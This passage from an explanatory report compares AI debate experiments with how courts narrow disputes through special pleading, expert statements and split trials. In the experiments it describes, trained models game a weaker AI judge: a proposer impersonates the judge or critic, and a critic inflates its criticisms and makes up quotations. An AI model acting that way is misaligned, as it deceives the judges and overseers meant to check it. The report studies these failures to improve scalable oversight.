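The 28 test questions covered programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was a smaller Qwen model. For each question, the debaters produced 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took more than 50,000 calls to the model and cost about $500 per question.

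On the programming questions, choosing answers by the judge's rating alone raised their win rate but made them less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and the visual puzzles but lowered it on the formal proofs, where giving the proposer more room to think helped more than debate. Using the most damaging of several critiques instead of an ordinary one made no detectable difference to accuracy.

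Testing narrowing in this way would be expensive because the number of calls multiplies with every turn. One more turn with 20 alternatives would add a million calls and, at the same price per call, bring the cost to about $10,000 a question. Arcadia Alignment's list of things it wants to test next does include rules that reward splitting a problem into simpler subclaims.

### Training against an AI judge

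The August 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used real reinforcement learning, again with no rule for narrowing. One copy of a model (Alice) solves a maths problem, another copy (Bob) criticises the solution, and a weaker model judges whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of eight verdicts in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. The researchers compared this with training Alice with the same judge but without Bob.

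Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, she was impersonating the judge or Bob in about 90% of her answers. With Bob, her accuracy rose more slowly but stayed near its peak.

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
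| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with an AI judge and training with the correct answers. The gain of two percentage points is small, but Kenton and his co-authors put more weight on the stability, because developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

Bob also learned to fool the judge. In early tests, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, so the researchers limited him to between 50 and 150 words. In a blog post, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that accuracy collapsed without such a limit. Even with the limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters and called Alice's mistakes catastrophic. The researchers can tolerate this to some extent because they keep only Alice's first answer when the model goes into use, so Bob's lies are acceptable as long as his criticism makes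 her more accurate. But they worry that the word limit also prevents him from explaining subtle errors.

Kenton and colleagues describe another, less encouraging reinforcement-learning experiment from July 2026, which used a similar setup with easier maths problems. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic won more often with spurious criticisms, and the judge's verdicts got worse. They note that the model could solve most of the problems before training, which left less room to see whether debate helped it learn.

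Their experiment shows a drawback of not narrowing. The judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right. An answer can be right even if a step in its argument is wrong, so a judge who accepted Bob's criticism might still have had to solve the problem from the beginning. In a narrowing debate, the verdict would depend on the disputed step.

Narrowing might not help if the judge is stubborn or inconsistent, which the researchers suspect was the problem in a separate test. They gave Bob fixed solutions and rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. He learned this only slowly, even though other training showed he could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

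### When an extra round helps

These experiments seem to disagree about whether another round is worth having.

| Experiment | How the judge rules | What the researchers measured | Effect of adding a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | After reasoning in writing | Verdicts on given answers | None they could detect |
| Arcadia Alignment | In a single word, without reasoning | Accuracy of the answers that win | Better on code and puzzles, worse on proofs |
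| Kenton and colleagues, standard judge | After reasoning | Accuracy after training | None in early tests |
| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge | In under 50 words, without hidden reasoning | Accuracy after training | Better |

The results can all be right, partly because an extra turn can matter more when answers compete for the judge's approval. Suppose one answer in 100 is wrong but would fool the judge unless the debate had another turn. In a test on ordinary answers, that turn would change one verdict in 100, too few to notice in most of these experiments. But a set of 20 answers has about an 18% chance of containing at least one such answer, which would be selected if the judge rated it highest. Reinforcement learning goes through far more answers and rewards those the judge approves, including wrong ones that fool it.

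The judge's ability also matters. A judge who can work through a problem alone needs less help from the debaters, which would explain why Kenton and colleagues saw a benefit only after they weakened their judge. Alice became nearly as accurate when trained with the weakened judge and a rebuttal as with the standard judge and no rebuttal. But the judge's ability can't be the whole explanation, because rebuttals didn't help even the weakest judge in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues.

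The critics also behaved differently. When the critics in *Debate Helps Weak Judges* made mistakes, they usually approved wrong answers rather than inventing objections to right ones, so a proposer with a right answer had little to rebut. Bob, by contrast, was rewarded for defeating Alice, and with the weakened judge he often made up quotations from her solution, which she could point out in a rebuttal.

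These experiments don't measure the value of narrowing. In all of them, an extra round lets the debaters say more about the same answer, and the judge must read more before ruling on all of it. In a narrowing debate, an extra round leaves the judge with a smaller claim to decide. Whether a rebuttal helped in these experiments is therefore not evidence for or against narrowing.

### The missing comparison

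A limited search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no experiment that directly compares ways of choosing a subclaim. The closest work is by Guan and Hou, who describe a second version of their game in which a challenger picks the subclaim to attack. It has the same depth, number of subclaims and computing budget as the prover-estimator version, but they report no results for it. Even with results, the comparison would have changed both who picks the subclaim and whether the opponent states probabilities.

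The missing experiment would change only the selection rule and keep the questions and the judges' time the same. Researchers could begin with written argument trees, half for true conclusions and half for false ones, and test every rule on the same arguments. They could then randomly assign judges to debates in which the challenger chooses, the defender chooses, the judge chooses, or a weighted random draw decides. The challenger would state probabilities for the subclaims in every group, so that only the selection rule differs. A fifth group would spend the same time reading the same arguments with no narrowing.

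The false arguments should include some with errors that a knowledgeable challenger can find and some with errors that neither debater can locate. If the theory is right, letting the challenger choose the branch should work best on the first kind and lose its advantage on the second. To tell whether a debate failed because of the choice of branch or because of the judge, the researchers would also need to record whether it reached a false claim and whether the judge then ruled on that claim correctly.

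Equal time has to mean equal time per question. A random draw is meant to be repeated many times, so the judge might make ten one-minute rulings instead of spending ten minutes on one debate. With a sensitivity of 4 and a single division, ten draws would catch a false claim at least 94% of the time. With three divisions, that minimum falls to about 15%. An experiment that used only shallow trees could therefore make random sampling look much better than it would be on long arguments. The experiment would also have to account for judges' mistakes, since an honest defender is more likely to lose at least once over ten rulings than over one.

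The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. Researchers would need about 200 independent judgments for each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 90% accuracy. With five groups of 200 judgments at 10 minutes each, judging would take about 167 hours, plus the time to write the arguments and train the judges. Detecting smaller differences would take many more judgments.

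A dishonest defender who knows the selection rule can write an argument to suit it, and a test with fixed arguments would miss this effect. A second stage would therefore keep the same questions and judges but let the debaters write their own arguments, and eventually train AI debaters separately under each rule.

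## What does the narrowing of issues in courts and arbitration show?

For centuries, courts have made opponents narrow their disputes. English courts once required the parties to reduce a lawsuit to one disputed point, then abandoned the practice because too many cases depended on how skilfully lawyers had drafted their documents. Courts and arbitrators now narrow disputes more loosely. Researchers have studied how this affects time, cost and who wins, but not whether it makes verdicts more accurate.

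### Pleading to a single point

Under the old system, called special pleading, the parties exchanged written statements before trial. Each party had to answer the other's last statement by denying a fact, admitting the facts and adding a new one that changed their effect, or arguing that the facts made no legal difference even if true. The exchange ended when one side asserted something and the other denied it. In *Knowles v. Gee* (1850), the New York Supreme Court explained that the parties reached this disputed point without any action by the court, and that deciding it disposed of the case.

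Suppose a farmer sues a neighbour over cattle.

| Statement | Made by | What it says |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Farmer | Your cattle grazed in my field |
| Plea | Neighbour | They did, but I have a right to graze my cattle there |
| Replication | Farmer | You had that right, but you signed a deed giving it up |
| Rejoinder | Neighbour | I never signed the deed |

The jury decides only whether the neighbour signed the deed. The neighbour has admitted that the cattle were in the field, so the farmer doesn't have to prove it. Pleas like the neighbour's once began with the words "True it is, that".

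Two of the three answers match moves in an AI debate. Denying a fact is like disputing a subclaim. Arguing that the facts make no legal difference, which lawyers called a demurrer, is like disputing the inference step. A judge decided a demurrer without a jury.

One denial could decide a whole case for the same reason that one false subclaim can defeat a conclusion that depends on every subclaim. In the American case *Yatter v. Pitkin & Miller*, the court said that if a claim depends on several facts, denying one of them answers the whole claim. In *Kimball v. Boston, Concord & Montreal Railroad* (1882), Judge Rowell said English courts had allowed such denials to confine the evidence to a single point.

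A party who disputed two points at once broke the rule against duplicity, which here means doubleness, not dishonesty. The court in *Hereford v. Crow* gave the example of a reply that denies two facts when the defence depends on both.

It wasn't always clear what counted as one point. In an old textbook case about grazing, the landowner denied that the cattle belonged to the defendant, that they were kept on the land that carried the grazing right, and that they were a kind of animal the right covered. The defendant objected that these were three separate facts, but the court treated them as parts of one point. That argument had to be settled before anyone could decide whether the cattle were allowed in the field.

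### Why England gave it up

Special pleading could force a party to rest the whole case on one point. A defendant with three independent defences, each with a 40% chance of success, would have a 78% chance of winning if allowed to use all three, but only a 40% chance if limited to one. An early eighteenth-century English statute, passed under Queen Anne, let defendants plead several defences. In many cases they could also plead the "general issue", a broad denial that left most of the facts in dispute until trial. Both options protected defendants from choosing the wrong defence, but left more for the jury to decide.

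In 1834, English judges restricted the general issue to narrow disputes again. Defendants then had to set out more of their defences in the technical form, which gave lawyers more opportunities to make mistakes and argue about them. A party with a good case could lose because their lawyer had denied the wrong fact or used the wrong wording.

Parliament abolished many purely formal objections in the Common Law Procedure Act 1852. The Judicature Acts of 1873 and 1875 then replaced the old system with plainer, more easily amended statements of the important facts. Many American states also replaced common-law pleading by statute in the nineteenth century, according to Lehman and Phelps's *Common-Law Pleading*.

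An honest AI debater could lose in much the same way by contesting the wrong subclaim or wording an objection badly.

### How courts narrow disputes now

Modern procedures shorten the list of disputed points without requiring the parties to reduce it to one.

| Procedure | Who does the narrowing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for admission in US federal courts | Each party asks the other to admit specific facts | Facts that nobody has to prove at trial |
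| Pretrial conferences in US federal courts | The judge and the lawyers | An order setting out what remains for trial |
| Experts' joint statements in England | The opposing experts | A list of agreed and disputed points, with reasons |
| Scott schedules in construction disputes | Both parties, one item at a time | A table of defects with each side's position and space for the judge's ruling |
| Redfern schedules in arbitration | The parties, then the arbitrators | A table of requested documents, with reasons, objections and rulings |

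In US federal courts, a party who doesn't answer a request for admission within 30 days normally counts as having admitted the fact. If a party refuses to admit something that the opponent later proves, the court can order that party to pay the cost of proving it, unless they had a good reason to refuse.

Part 35 of the English Civil Procedure Rules governs expert evidence. Each side's expert writes a report, and then the experts meet and write a joint statement. Judge David Grant calls the joint statement "often one of the most valuable documents in the case" in the Civil Justice Council's *Concurrent Expert Evidence and 'Hot-Tubbing' in English Litigation since the 'Jackson Reforms'* (2016).

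Joint statements work only if experts are free to agree. Australian courts hold similar meetings, usually without lawyers. *Merton and the Hot Tub* (Edmond, 2009) quotes a New South Wales rule that forbids experts to follow instructions to avoid agreement. Normally, only the points the experts still dispute remain open at trial.

A case about importing Asian elephants into Australian zoos shows that opponents can narrow a dispute without much help. The president of the country's Administrative Appeals Tribunal describes it in a *Speech delivered to the 16th Inter-Pacific Bar Association Conference 2006, Sydney* (2006). Two of the experts were in Britain. One worked for an animal-welfare charity, and the other directed an association of zoos and aquariums. They met by telephone, far from the lawyers, and produced a detailed list of points they agreed and disagreed on. At the hearing, the charity's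 expert outlined these points, and the other expert accepted the outline.

### How much time do split trials save?

A court can also decide one issue before hearing evidence on another. In a split trial over an injury, the jury first decides whether the defendant is liable. The trial ends there unless the jury finds liability, in which case it goes on to hear evidence about how much the defendant should pay. Weinstein's *Routine Bifurcation of Jury Negligence Trials* discusses a rule for splitting trials this way, which the federal court in Chicago adopted to reduce congestion.

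Hans Zeisel and Thomas Callahan studied how splitting trials affected trial time in 1963. Ideally, they would have split a random half of the trials, but they expected judges to object to leaving that decision to chance. However, the court already assigned cases to its judges at random, and some judges split trials much more often than others. Zeisel and Callahan could therefore compare judges who had received similar cases, as Zeisel (1968) explains in *Methodological Problems and Techniques in Sociolegal Research*.

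Judges who split more of their trials, with liability decided before damages, had shorter trials on average. Zeisel and Callahan estimated from this trend that splitting would reduce the average from 3.8 days to 3.0, or by about 20%. In a third of the cases, the jury found no liability, so nobody had to argue about damages. When the jury did find liability, the parties usually settled the amount quickly.

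Those settlements probably account for part of the saving. If time had been saved only in the one-third of cases that ended on liability, those cases would have had to be 2.4 days shorter on average to reduce the overall average by 0.8 days.

Random assignment made the cases comparable, but the judges could still differ. A judge who liked to split trials might also have allowed less repetition or kept lawyers to stricter time limits. Zeisel called the conclusion tentative, and the figure supports the claim that split trials were shorter more strongly than the claim that splitting alone made them 20% shorter.

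Splitting may also affect who wins. *Issue Bifurcation*, published by the law firm network USLAW, describes a 1966 study in which plaintiffs won 66% of ordinary trials but only 44% of split ones. This may be because juries feel less sympathy when they haven't heard about the plaintiff's injuries, or because judges split the trials in which liability was most doubtful. USLAW calls the study's case selection questionable. Even if splitting did cause the difference, the figures don't show which juries were right.

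Another experiment gives a reason to doubt that formal narrowing always helps. State courts in New Jersey randomly assigned lawsuits either to a mandatory pretrial conference or to one held only if a party asked for it. According to Zeisel, 43% of the lawsuits in the second group had a conference, but the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in settlements, trial length or any other outcome they measured. Conferences may still have helped the parties who asked for them, so the result suggests only that requiring them in every case added work without a measurable benefit.

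Savings at trial also affect few lawsuits. Engstrom (2018) reports in *The Diminished Trial* that trials resolved about 20% of US federal civil cases in 1938, but only 2.2% reached trial by 2000. At that rate, 1,000 lawsuits would produce 22 trials, and saving 0.8 days per trial would save about 18 days in all. Narrowing could save more if it also helped parties settle, but the New Jersey experiment found no sign that compulsory conferences helped them do so.

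### Questioning experts together

Some courts use the experts' joint statement as the agenda for concurrent evidence, also called hot-tubbing, in which the opposing experts testify together. The judge usually leads them through the disputed points one at a time, and lawyers can then ask questions.

Genn (2012), in *Manchester Concurrent Evidence Pilot*, evaluated the method in three English trials, using 16 questionnaires from judges, lawyers and experts. In one trial, where the parties disagreed about a boundary by around 10 centimetres, the judge thought the method had halved the court time, but the parties had already paid most of their costs. Several lawyers pointed out that experts charge by the day, so finishing a few hours early saves no money. Genn considered the data insufficient for firm conclusions.

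The Civil Justice Council later received survey responses from 14 judges, 33 lawyers and 51 experts.

| Share who thought concurrent evidence | Judges | Lawyers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved hearing time | 100% | 56% | 73% |
| Improved the evidence | 83% | 84% | 60% |
| Saved the parties money | 33% | 28% | 45% |

The judges' estimates of time saved were often large. In a dispute between Google and an online map company, the economists' evidence took one day instead of an expected two. In another case, expert evidence took three days, and the judge thought it would otherwise have taken five. But judges have to study the material closely enough to lead the questioning, and the Civil Justice Council warns that this preparation can take longer than the time saved at trial.

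The Australian tribunal's president gives an even larger estimate, saying that a hearing about the boundaries of a wine region took five weeks instead of an expected six months. His tribunal also studied nearly 50 cases and found the method generally effective, but his speech gives no detailed results.

These figures compare actual hearings with what people thought would otherwise have happened. The English figures are also weak evidence about the value of joint statements, because English experts normally write them even when they give evidence separately. The survey therefore mainly measures the effect of questioning experts together after they have already narrowed their disagreements.

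The survey also shows problems that can arise when a judge controls the questions. One expert warned that a judge who doesn't understand the science may not ask the questions needed to clarify it. Another had to interrupt because he had spoken first and had no chance to answer the two experts who followed him. The Civil Justice Council recommended that judges consider letting lawyers ask questions after each topic, partly because experts can appear to agree when they don't. An AI or human judging a debate could also mistake apparent agreement for real agreement if neither debater has examined it.

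### When deciding one point first costs more

A court may decide a legal question before hearing evidence when the answer could end the case. Estates Gazette's *Tilling v Whiteman* reports a 1970s English dispute in which this approach went badly wrong.

Mrs Tilling and Miss Dossett jointly owned a cottage and let it to Miss Whiteman for two years. When she didn't leave, they relied on a law that allowed owners to recover a former home if they needed to live there again. Only Mrs Tilling wanted to return, so the county court judge first considered whether the law applied when just one of two owners needed the home. He decided it didn't and dismissed the claim without hearing evidence about whether Mrs Tilling needed the cottage.

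The Court of Appeal agreed by two votes to one, but the House of Lords, then the highest court, reversed the decision by four votes to one. Nine judges had now considered the legal question, and five had sided with Mrs Tilling. The case still had to return to the county court for a judge to hear the evidence and decide whether she needed the cottage.

Lord Scarman said that "an extra half-hour or so" of evidence at the start would have avoided this. The case would have ended there if the judge had disbelieved Mrs Tilling, and the House of Lords could have settled it if he had believed her. Scarman concluded that preliminary points of law are "too often treacherous short cuts".

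Suppose the remaining issues would take time b to hear, and deciding one point first has a probability p of ending the case for good, even after any appeal. If it doesn't end the case, the delay and repeated work cost an extra amount of time c. The average saving is

p × b − (1 − p) × c.

With half an hour of evidence left to hear, even a 90% chance of ending the case saves only 27 minutes on average. If the other 10% of cases take more than four and a half extra hours on average, they outweigh that saving. This case also had simple facts and a hard legal question. Lord Wilberforce, who also heard the appeal, said courts should normally use preliminary points only when the facts are complicated and the legal question is short and easy.

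Other judges have given similar warnings. In *RG Carter Ltd v Clarke* (1990), Lord Donaldson said in the Court of Appeal that a judge should be willing to decide even a difficult legal question if the answer would end the case. He distinguished such questions from those whose answers would leave other issues open, save little money or depend on facts nobody had established. In *Richards v Naum* (1967), a defamation case, the same court considered a preliminary trial of whether the law protected the statement from a lawsuit. It cancelled that trial because the answer might depend on facts missing from the written claim.

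### Comparing courts with AI debates

Barnes and colleagues' 2019 rules share features with old and modern court procedures, but they give the last disputed point more power than modern courts usually do.

| | Special pleading | Modern courts | 2019 debate rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the issue? | The parties, through their replies | The judge, the parties or their experts | A debater chooses among contested objections |
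| What happens to someone who evades? | An unanswered fact counts as admitted | The court may treat the fact as admitted or order payment | The opponent can quote the evasion to the judge |
| What does a concession bind? | The party for the rest of the case | Usually the party, but a court may allow them to withdraw it | The debater, whose argument now includes the objection |
| What if the issue doesn't settle the case? | The court could make the parties plead again | The court hears the remaining issues | The winner of the last round still wins the debate |

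The last difference would have mattered in *Tilling v Whiteman*. Under the debate rules, Miss Whiteman would have lost the cottage as soon as she lost the legal argument, even if Mrs Tilling didn't need to live there. An honest debater must therefore think carefully before staking the debate on an inference when one of the facts may also be false.

Experts' concessions are less binding than the table suggests. In England, an agreement between experts doesn't bind the parties unless the parties expressly accept it, so an expert can admit a weakness without giving up the case. AI debaters have more reason to withhold agreement because they act as both expert and party, and may lose the debate if they concede a point.

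Courts can also make a party pay for forcing an opponent to prove an obvious fact. The recursion payments proposed by Barnes and Christiano charge a debater for choosing the next claim, whether or not that debater is right. A court-style rule would instead charge a debater for disputing a claim that later proves true. That rule might discourage delay without penalising honest debaters who pursue real errors, but it would require a reliable ruling on each disputed claim.

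People who argue reasonably can also face such penalties. Miss Whiteman had won in two courts, and Lord Scarman said she had an "eminently arguable case". But after she lost the final appeal, the House of Lords ordered her to pay Mrs Tilling's costs in both appeals. Under a similar rule in AI debate, honest debaters could learn to abandon difficult objections that have a good chance of being right.

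Courts have other ways to correct mistakes. A judge can let a party amend a claim, and a higher court can reverse a ruling. Courts can also hear witnesses whom neither side controls and order people to produce documents. A debate judge who sees only a transcript depends on what the debaters choose to show, and the 2019 rules provide no appeal if the last ruling is wrong.

Evidence from concurrent hearings is especially hard to apply to AI debate, because researchers studying AI debate have to assume that one debater may be lying throughout. The Manchester pilot excluded cases in which anyone doubted an expert's credibility or independence, and the Civil Justice Council also advises against using concurrent hearings to resolve such doubts.
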